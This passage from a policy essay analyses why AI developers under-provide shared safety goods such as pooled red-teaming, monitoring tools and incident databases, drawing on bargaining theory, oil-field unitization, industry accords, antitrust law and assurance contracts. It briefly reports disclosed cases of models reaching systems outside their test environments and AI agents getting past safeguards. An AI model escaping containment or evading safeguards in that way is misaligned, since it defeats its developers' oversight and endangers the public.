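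The same thing can happen in larger clubs. In the model with six identical firms and a negligible fixed cost, the full club breaks up once an outsider can keep more than about 55 percent of its gain from late access. At 75 percent, only three firms join, and they spend 39 percent of the efficient amount. Everyone would join if the club could commit never to sell access, but it would always be tempted to sell. A safety club has another reason to let latecomers in, since an unsafe outsider could endanger its members.

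With only two parties, the problem may be solvable. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, models parties that can negotiate contracts about any actions they can take. With two parties, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency condition is efficient, whether or not participation is compulsory. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, in some situations every such equilibrium is inefficient.

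### Hiding what the good is worth

So far we have assumed that each developer knows what the tool is worth to the others. In practice, a developer knows far more than its rivals about what it would gain from a shared test suite, because that depends on its unreleased models and the tests it already runs. It can use this knowledge to pay less.

Suppose a test suite is worth either $1 million or $3 million to each developer, with equal probability and independently of the others. Only the developer knows which amount applies to it. Each model needs its own tests, so the suite costs $1.5 million per developer. A mediator asks each developer what the suite is worth to it and sets payments based on the answers.

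A developer with the low value won't pay more than $1 million, so to cover the suite's cost of $1.5 million per developer, the mediator has to collect more than $1.5 million from those with the high value. But a high-value developer can claim to have the low value and pay less, risking only that the suite won't be built. Under a rule that builds the suite whenever its total value covers the cost, the lie would stop it half the time with two developers, so a high-value developer will pay more to avoid that risk. With twelve, the lie would stop it only if exactly two of the other eleven have the high value, which happens 2.7 percent of the time. The mediator then can't charge high-value developers much more than low-value ones without giving them a reason to lie, so it raises little more than $1 million of the $1.5 million it needs per developer.

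The mediator can make lying riskier by refusing to build some suites that are worth having. The last column below shows how often the suite gets built under the scheme that does the most good overall, among schemes where no developer expects to lose by taking part, no developer gains by lying, and payments cover the cost on average.

| Developers | Chance that one lie stops the suite, if it gets built whenever worthwhile | Chance that the suite is worth its cost | Chance that the best voluntary scheme builds it |
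|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 16% | 89% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 2.7% | 98% | 45% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 2% |

As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that the suite is worth building and almost certain that nobody builds it.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove the general result. A group faces a yes-or-no decision, and every member must agree. Each member privately knows what a "yes" is worth to it, which may be negative, and these values are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of members increases. They also give an example in which everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient answer and the probability still goes to zero. For a public good, the theorem applies when the cost rises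 in proportion to the number of members, as the cost of the test suite does.

Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, reaches the same pessimistic conclusion under different assumptions. He studies a profit-seeking supplier that guards against worst cases instead of relying on a single forecast of what its customers will pay. This caution leads to efficient outcomes in auctions. But for a public good with a constant cost per person, a large group has an appreciable chance of getting the good only when nearly all its members value it highly.

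*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) covers groups whose members' values are partly related, so that a party may know a good deal about its neighbours but little about distant members. It also covers changes that hurt some members. Those who gain have a reason to understate their gains, and those who lose have a reason to exaggerate their losses to claim more compensation. Only the fear of stopping a change they want discourages members from lying, and this fear fades as the group grows until, in the limit, the outcome no longer depends on what anybody wants.

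In large groups, then, bargaining either leaves things almost as they were or becomes coercive and violates some members' rights. Lehrer and Neeman count an outcome as coercive if it goes through even though some member would have vetoed it, however small that member's loss. A levy that raised hundreds of millions of dollars for safety work and left one small company $1,000 worse off would be coercive in this sense. Their result requires bargaining to be anonymous, meaning that outcomes depend on what members report and not on who they are. They defend this requirement partly by arguing that tracking every member's position relative to every other would take too much effort in a large group, but it wouldn't among a few well-known AI labs.

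### When large groups can still agree

Some shared goods cost no more when more parties use them. For goods that nobody values at less than zero, *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) finds that whether a large group can fund them voluntarily depends on how fast the cost grows with the number of parties. With independent private values, the most that a voluntary scheme can collect grows only as the square root of that number. A group of 100 can raise roughly twice as much as a group of 25, although it gets about four times the benefit. If the cost grows faster than the square root, the chance that the good is provided goes to zero as the group grows. If the cost grows more slowly, a scheme exists under which that chance approaches one.

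Under this scheme, the good is built unless the total reported value falls well below the total expected for a group of that size. If it is built, each party pays the lowest value it could have reported without stopping the project. No party can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The mediator needs to know only the average value, which an industry survey might supply.

This makes a content filter or monitoring tool the most favourable case of the three safety goods. Its cost is mostly fixed, and each new user adds more potential revenue than expense. Pooled red-teaming looks worse because every additional model needs testers. Incident data probably fall in between, because the cost of the database is largely fixed but the cost of investigations rises with every report. Some developers may also expect a shared incident record to do them more harm than good, and Xi and Xie's result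 doesn't cover parties who place a negative value on the good.

Even a tool with a fixed cost is subject to the free riding that Dixit and Olson describe. In Xi and Xie's model, a party that refuses the deal gets nothing, as if it could veto the project. Refusing becomes much more attractive if the others can build and publish the tool without it. The monitoring tool in the earlier example had a fixed cost of $25 million, yet its chance of being built fell from 100 percent with three developers to 5 percent with twelve.

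The assumption that values are independent may also be too pessimistic. A new attack that works on one model often threatens others, so developers that learn of it are likely to revise their estimates of a test suite's value together. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why this correlation helps. In its model, a group of people must all consent to a polluting plant, and each privately knows how much it would bother them. Because the same scientific findings shape their opinions, a mediator can use the others' reports to judge whether one person's claim is plausible. The mediator can then use payments to discourage exaggeration, for example by compensating those who report great harm only if everyone reports great harm.

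With many people, this scheme can be fully efficient if the budget has to balance only on average. A funder, presumably a government, must then be able and willing to lose a lot of money sometimes and recover it at other times. If the budget must balance every time, the chance of success no longer falls to zero, but Pesendorfer doesn't show that it reaches the efficient level. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that such schemes would work in practice, because the mediator would have to know exactly how each party's beliefs about the others relate to its own preferences.

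Changing who holds which rights can also help. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman 1999) identifies ways of assigning property rights under which voluntary bargaining over a public good is efficient, or becomes efficient with only slight coercion. Giving a group more time seems less useful. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey 2024), members can wait to see who else commits before joining. The group always has some chance of success, but a large group either succeeds immediately or never does.

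### A few large developers and many small ones

We can learn little about five or six frontier developers from theorems about the limit of large numbers. In the test-suite example, private information reduces the chance of a worthwhile deal among six developers from 89 to 62.5 percent. That is a real loss, but bargaining is still well worth trying. The incentive to stay away is a more serious problem at this size. In the monitoring-tool example, it lowers the chance of such a deal to 13 percent with five developers and 9 percent with six.

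Those two figures are probably too pessimistic for real frontier developers, since they are for identical companies that choose at the same time and can't arrange who will join. Real developers differ in size, deal with each other repeatedly and can see who took part last time. The largest might accept that it has to be one of the three. A chief executive can also phone two others and agree on who will join, although Hong and Lim's results suggest that talk alone may not be enough.

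An agreement seems less likely to succeed if it also needs the signatures of hundreds of smaller companies. None of them is likely to be pivotal, none has much reason to be honest about how much it would benefit, and negotiating with all of them would be expensive. Whether this matters depends on the good. A few frontier developers could pay for a safety tool without the smaller companies and lose little revenue by leaving them out. But they couldn't produce a full incident record without those companies, which hold some of the incident data.

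Because red-teaming partly depends on the weakest participant, a company with a capable model gains little by free riding but has a lot of bargaining power. It can become a holdout, refusing to join unless the others pay for its tests or soften the rules. If all six developers try this at once, their demands may add up to more than the agreement is worth.

### Oil fields

The fullest field evidence on such failures comes from the American oil industry. Several companies often hold leases above a single underground reservoir, and the oil moves towards whoever pumps. Each company therefore drills more wells than the field needs and pumps too fast, which wastes money and leaves oil in the ground. The remedy is unitization, in which one operator runs the whole field and the companies divide the profits by an agreed formula. This saves on drilling and can raise a field's total output to two to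 five times what it would otherwise be.

Oil companies knew this, and many still failed to agree. Libecap and Wiggins, in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied unitization from 1948 to 1975 in Oklahoma, in Texas and on federal land in Wyoming. In 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, units that covered a whole reservoir still produced only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's. Lehrer and Neeman call this the most striking example of the difficulty they describe. They also cite Libecap's wider case studies of changes in property rights, in which reform was slower and less effective when there were many parties and more uncertainty about who would gain what.

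Most oil states responded with limited compulsion. Resources' *Oil and the Law of Capture* describes laws that let a regulator force the remaining owners into a unit once a large majority has agreed. An owner who loses the vote gives up the right to drill separately and receives a share of the proceeds. The State Oil and Gas Board of Alabama's *Fieldwide Unitization* (2011) reports that almost every state had a law on unitizing all or part of a field by 2011. Such a law ends the veto of the last few holdouts but leaves most owners with a say over the terms.

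*Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* describes Oklahoma's unitization statute as the most liberal of any major oil-producing state and Texas's as the most restrictive. The Texas Observer (1973) reported that Texas law required virtually 100 percent agreement among a field's owners. The share of production from whole-reservoir units was 18 percentage points higher in Oklahoma, almost twice Texas's share, so Oklahoma's law probably helped. But land ownership patterns also differed between the states, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Even in Oklahoma, 62 percent of production came from outside whole-reservoir units.

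Some of the companies that refused may have had good reason. Smith and Libecap (2001) show in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that when a field contains both oil and gas, running it as a unit may be no better than separate operation, because the owners' interests conflict. Developers with very different products could have the same trouble agreeing on a common test programme. Oil is also rival, unlike the three safety goods, so a company outside the unit keeps pumping oil that the members could have had. An AI free rider does less direct harm, so other developers may feel less urgency about forcing it to join.

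Libecap and Wiggins conclude that the forces that block private agreement also limit what regulation can achieve, which may be the study's most important finding for AI policy. By 1973, unitization bills had been coming before the Texas legislature for more than a decade, and independent operators had defeated them every time. They feared that the major companies would run the units, and that the majors' expensive engineers would out-argue their own before the state regulator and leave them with less than their fair share. Small AI companies could have similar fears about a compulsory testing scheme designed around the largest labs, and they too could lobby legislators against it.

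## How much have AI developers contributed voluntarily?

Several frontier developers exchange confidential safety information, and some have jointly funded a modest amount of research. Companies signed their newest agreement at the White House in September 2026, and most of their promises in it concern the safety of their own models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum contributes to shared goods mainly through a research fund and a private channel for safety information.

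Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement behind its information-sharing channel in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of a cyberattack as examples of threat information. Companies are expected to give something to their rivals under the agreement, which is rare among AI safety pledges. But Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether all six members contribute or one or two supply most of the material.

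The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has a little over $10 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money came from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic funders: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund pays independent researchers to study risks from frontier models and develop standardised tests. It has made two rounds of grants, the second chosen from more than 100 proposals and announced in December 2025. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

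Ten million dollars is a small sum in this industry. Felstead cites a news report that Meta offered one specialist from Apple a pay package of more than $200 million, about twenty times the size of the fund.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

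1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

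All four commitments concern a company's own models. The auditor reports to the company's board, and a company could comply in full without sharing any test results with other developers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Useful standards would be a shared good once published, since any developer could use them, but a company could keep this promise just by attending the meetings.

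*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that the accord set no penalties and, at first, no timeline. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

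On 3 December, the signatories met Trump's AI task force and agreed to some deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that second date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems fair, since anyone can now check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model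 safety’*, 2026).

### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis wrote that the organisation would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs are modelling the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early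 in 2027, without government oversight.

Li (李) gives the fullest account of the Authority's planned tasks in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of that report for a Chinese financial news site. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Common reporting rules would make companies' incident records comparable, and any developer could hire the accredited auditors.

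How much members would have to contribute depends on decisions that the planners had not yet made. They were still discussing whether the Authority should run tests itself, which would require money, computing power and access to models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some planners doubted that it had the resources to do enough. The planners had not settled the membership rules either, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

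The planners expected the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many open-weight developers, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

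The three labs had originally wanted federal oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. Then a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and reports that the White House told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before it would get more involved. Within a week of The Information's report, the White House instead had a voluntary agreement that Zuckerberg had drafted and Huang had gathered support for.

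### Who joins, and who stays out

| Arrangement | Participating companies | What they contribute to others |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, late 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Part of a fund of just over $10 million |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, for members |
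| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Meetings about common standards |
| Standards Authority, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards, probably money, perhaps testing |

Some of this fits the theory that a few parties contribute to a shared good while the rest use it without contributing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row. All six members of the Forum signed the agreement whose benefits go only to members, but only four companies paid into the fund, whose research can help everyone. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because Amazon and Meta weren't yet members when the fund began.

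Free riding doesn't explain the accord very well. Microsoft and Amazon gained little by staying out, since the signatories promised little that outsiders could use. They may have disliked the terms or seen no advantage in signing. Meta's expected absence from the Standards Authority is also ambiguous. Meta could use published standards without contributing to them, which would make it a free rider, but the founders may also be setting the membership terms to exclude it. If Gomez is right that the rules will favour the labs that write them, outsiders won't be able to free ride.

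In the previous section's bargaining models, the size of the contribution was also fixed. Real negotiators can get more signatures by asking for less, and the accord looks like an example. It brought in Nvidia and SpaceX, which aren't members of the Forum, with commitments that required them to give up almost nothing for anyone else's benefit. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much of a shared good an agreement will produce.

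### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The accord is too new to judge, but researchers have assessed an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on eight subjects, including outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights (parameters). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scores each company on its public disclosures.

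OpenAI came first with 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the rubric gave no credit for work done in private, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the public had no way to tell whether those eleven companies had kept their word.

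The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them for the next disaster. In 1989 the main American trade association made its members adopt a code of environmental and safety practices called Responsible Care. Members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

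King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. They adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join for the reputation and don't do the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members.

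The accord is fairly similar to Responsible Care. In both cases, companies promised to look after their own operations, the main thing they shared was a reputation, and nobody faced a penalty for falling short. The accord asks for outside auditors from the start, whereas Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory only much later. But King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care's results because the law already required factories to publish their emissions. AI companies publish nothing so uniform about the safety of their models, so if the accord failed in the same way, people could take longer to notice.

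### What voluntary work does well

Voluntary cooperation can move quickly. The accord's signatories went from a draft to dated commitments in about ten weeks, and the Forum's members agreed to share threat information without waiting for legislation. Companies can also revise an informal arrangement when a new kind of attack appears, while a statute that lists what they must share may soon be out of date.

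AI developers know more about their unreleased models than a regulator does. A developer may informally brief an agency on early results from its own red-teaming, as Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes, and might hold back if every such conversation created a legal record. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 although no law required it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have also publicly disclosed cases where their models reached systems outside a test environment, including four cases at Anthropic. These disclosures have given other developers incident data that isn't requested under the accord.

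Some companies give much more than an equal split would require. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of a £27 million alignment research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a February 2026 government announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists grants. Microsoft and others are also contributing. OpenAI's share is probably worth more than half of the AI Safety Fund. Developers that gave nothing can still use whatever the researchers publish. A levy on all developers might raise more, but it could crowd out some of these gifts.

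### Antitrust law

Antitrust law can also make it risky for competitors to cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits, and weigh the harms and benefits of others. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

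Felstead examines whether a safety agreement might break the law by restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint promise to delay new models looks most like a restriction of output. Exchanging jailbreaks seems much safer legally, although detailed test results could reveal what a rival is about to release. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter labs from cooperating, even if they would win.

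On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The claim is unproven, but it arose from public statements, without any signed contract.

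Companies and experts disagree about whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. By 2026, Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A broad exemption could also protect companies that used safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out rivals.

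Companies can learn from guidance what federal enforcers think, but guidance doesn't bind judges or stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. The federal antitrust agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024 with their guidelines from 2000 that recognised the benefits of collaboration between competitors.

Congress could instead protect specific activities. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, deals with sharing information about AI threats, which is much narrower than a general waiver for safety talks. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of triple, for companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. A similar law could suit pooled red-teaming or a jointly built safety tool, but it wouldn't help much with an agreement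 to slow down.

The record so far suggests that antitrust law isn't the main reason developers share so little. The Forum's members were exchanging threat information well before anyone proposed a waiver, and when subscribers sued on 18 September, three of the defendant companies were openly planning a standards body. The law also doesn't stop a company acting alone from publishing a safety tool or giving money to independent researchers. Antitrust law matters most for costly joint commitments, especially limits on the pace of development.

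Compulsion would remove much of this legal risk. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent ceiling had not made an agreement with each other, because the city had imposed the ceiling. Courts have also shielded some rules of securities self-regulators from antitrust claims because a federal agency supervises those rules. The Standards Authority would copy FINRA's structure without that supervision, so its founders could be more exposed to antitrust claims than FINRA is.

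## What lies between unanimous agreement and compulsion?

A developer might promise to contribute if others do, join a club that excludes non-contributors, accept a safety duty in return for something it wants, or have to contribute after losing a vote. Each arrangement depends less on the developer's consent than the one before, and generally supplies more of the shared good.

### Contracts that bind only if others sign

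An assurance contract commits its signers only if enough others sign. Many crowdfunding sites work this way and return everyone's money if a campaign misses its target, so nobody has to fear paying for something that never gets built. But unless the contract requires every signature, a developer can still refuse and hope that enough others sign. If it does require every signature, a developer that expects even one other to refuse has no reason to sign, and if they all expect a refusal, none of them may sign.

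Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, adds a bonus for signers if too few people sign. In the earlier example, six developers would each gain $10 million from a monitoring tool costing $25 million. An entrepreneur could offer to build it if all six agree to pay $5 million each, and promise $200,000 to every signer if anyone refuses.

| What the other five do | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
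|---|---|---|
| All sign | $5 million | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $200,000 | $0 |

Each does better by signing, whatever the others do, so all six sign and nobody collects a bonus. The entrepreneur keeps $5 million after paying to build the tool, though competition from other entrepreneurs should push the price down towards $4.17 million each.

If five signatures were enough, a developer that expected the other five to sign would refuse and use the tool for free. The tool would still get built, because a developer that expected the contract to fail would sign to earn the bonus. Requiring all six signatures prevents free riding but lets any developer block the project. A developer that valued the tool at only $3 million would refuse to pay $5 million, and the entrepreneur would owe the other five a total of $1 million.

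Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses on 280 students. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each member privately learned what the project was worth to them, from 20 to 100 dollars, and could watch the pledges come in. Every project was worth at least one and a half times its cost.

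| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall of failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a refund | 43.5% | $86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | $29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | $50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less. When all pledges earned a bonus, many people waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some campaigns then just missed the target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) later showed in *Signaling Quality* that a bonus can also signal a good project, presumably because an organiser who expects to fail would be afraid to offer one.

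In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok concludes from the laboratory results that refund bonuses "work!" They clearly help, but even the best version left a third of the worthwhile projects tested unfunded. Somebody also has to risk the bonus money. For an AI safety tool, that could be a government or foundation, which would pay only if the developers failed to agree.

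Bonuses help much less when only each company knows what the shared good is worth to it. Suppose 100 companies could use a monitoring tool that costs $16 million, and each privately values it at between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Their expected total benefit is $50 million. According to Tabarrok's profit formula, the contract that raises the most requires about half the companies to sign, succeeds about half the time, and brings in about $2 million on average after bonuses. A contract that covered the tool's cost would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

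*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar reason for doubting that these contracts can raise much money: an organiser rarely knows of many people who definitely value the good above some minimum amount. That makes the contracts more promising for a few frontier developers with similar and fairly obvious stakes than for the whole industry.

### Shutting out those who don't pay

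The same 100 companies would pay far more if the organiser could keep non-payers from using the tool. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows that exclusion raises contributions because a company that understates how much it values the tool risks losing access, however large the group is.

Norman finds that a simple scheme is almost the best possible for a large group. The organiser sets a fixed fee, builds the tool if the fees cover the cost, and admits only those who pay. In this example, a fee of $500,000 would attract about half the companies and raise about $25 million, more than any other fee would. If the tool cost more than that, a large group would almost certainly go without it, even if it was worth far more than it cost. The tool in this example costs $16 million, so a fee of $250,000 is enough. About 75 companies would pay it, raising $18.75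 million and leaving a margin in case fewer sign up.

The other 25 companies would go without a tool worth $125,000 to them on average, although letting them use it would cost nothing. A profit-seeking provider would shut out even more companies, because it would charge $500,000.

When a safety good is restricted to those who pay for it, the bigger problem is that outsiders stay unsafe. The companies that refuse to pay are those that value the good least, and some of them may also care least about safety. Their users and bystanders lose protection without any say in the decision. Because the protection from red-teaming partly depends on the weakest participant, a testing club without the careless developers might do little to protect the public. Open tools would also have to be restricted, so university researchers would lose access to them.

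Exclusion suits incident data better, because a club can require reports instead of money for access. A company that contributes its own incidents can read other members' reports, and its contribution improves the shared data, though outsiders' incidents would still be missing.

### Conditions on something developers want

An insurer, a government buyer or a supplier of computing power can require a developer to contribute to shared safety goods as a condition of a deal the developer wants for other reasons. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could require its customers to report incidents to a shared database or join a testing pool. A developer that disliked the terms could go without insurance.

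Frontier developers would currently lose little by doing so. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the AI policies on sale in late 2025 covered only small and medium accidents. The largest companies can also use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI systems, though it didn't fund the paper. Trout expects insurers to charge a developer 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and to offer little or no cover far above $500 million.

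Trout therefore proposes a law that would require a few frontier developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, and would bar them from using captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government would make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool. Since all the developers would pay the same insurer, that insurer would have a reason to fund safety research that helped them all. Trout says the law would in effect force the developers into a joint venture on safety research.

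At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, although a mutual should charge less. Even a small part of these premiums would soon exceed the roughly $10 million in the AI Safety Fund. The insurer would probably spend that money on tests for dangerous capabilities and on ways to control untrustworthy AI agents. Trout doesn't expect an insurer to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' existing products.

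Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. American defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain military information. Similar clauses could require suppliers to report AI agents that get past their safeguards, or to publish their testing tools. But these conditions only reach developers that want government business, and they are weakest against those that earn almost all their revenue from other customers.

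A condition on access to computing power has the same limitation when only one supplier imposes it. A publicly funded computing centre could require its users to publish the safety tools they build there, and universities and small companies might well accept. Frontier developers could avoid the condition because they have their own data centres or rent from several suppliers. If all the major chip and cloud companies imposed it together, few developers could avoid it, but only because few could refuse and stay in business. Jointly refusing to serve developers who reject the condition could also break antitrust law.

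### Votes that bind the minority

Farmers have long used votes to make each other pay levies. Under the federal beef programme, American cattle producers pay $1 for each animal sold, which funds advertising and research. A rancher who didn't pay would still gain from higher demand for beef. In a 1988 referendum, 79 percent of those voting approved the levy, and the rest have had to pay too. Federal marketing orders for fruit and vegetables generally need the support of two thirds of the growers who vote, or of growers with two thirds of the crop. Objectors have taken several of these farm levies to the Supreme Court.

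Business improvement districts apply the same idea to city streets. *Volunteering to Be Taxed* (Brooks, 2006) describes how they work in Los Angeles, which had none until California changed its law in 1994. Some property owners propose a boundary, a budget and a formula for sharing the cost. All the owners then vote, with each vote weighted by what that owner would pay. If a majority approves, everyone in the district must pay for the next three to five years. A non-profit organisation spends the money on cleaning, marketing and often security patrols. By 2002 the city's 30 districts were spending almost $19 million a year, about a third of it on security.

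In the published version of *Volunteering to Be Taxed* (2008), Brooks found that crime in the districts fell by 6 to 10 percent. Simple comparisons could mislead because neighbourhoods choose whether to form a district, so Brooks also compared the districts with neighbourhoods that had considered forming one but hadn't, and with adjacent areas. Crime fell in the districts relative to each group, and crime moving next door couldn't explain all of the decline. Even if preventing violent crime were the only benefit, the districts would have spent $21,000 per violent crime averted, while each such crime has a social cost of at least $57,000.

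A vote would also work well for the 100 companies. An equal levy to pay for the $16 million tool would cost each company $160,000, so about 84 of them would vote for it. They wouldn't need to reveal exactly what the tool was worth to them, and everyone could use it.

| Arrangement | Chance that the tool gets built | Companies that can then use it | Companies that expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
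| Contract with refund bonuses | Under 1% | All 100 | None |
| $250,000 fee, non-payers shut out | Over 99% | About 75 | None |
| Equal levy approved by majority vote | Almost 100% | All 100 | About 16 |

The 16 losers would lose an average of $80,000 each, and the other companies would gain far more. But each company has one vote, however much it gains or loses. If ten companies each valued the tool at $5 million and the other 90 at $100,000, the tool would be worth $59 million in total, yet 90 companies would vote against the equal levy. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue could reduce this problem if larger companies benefit more.

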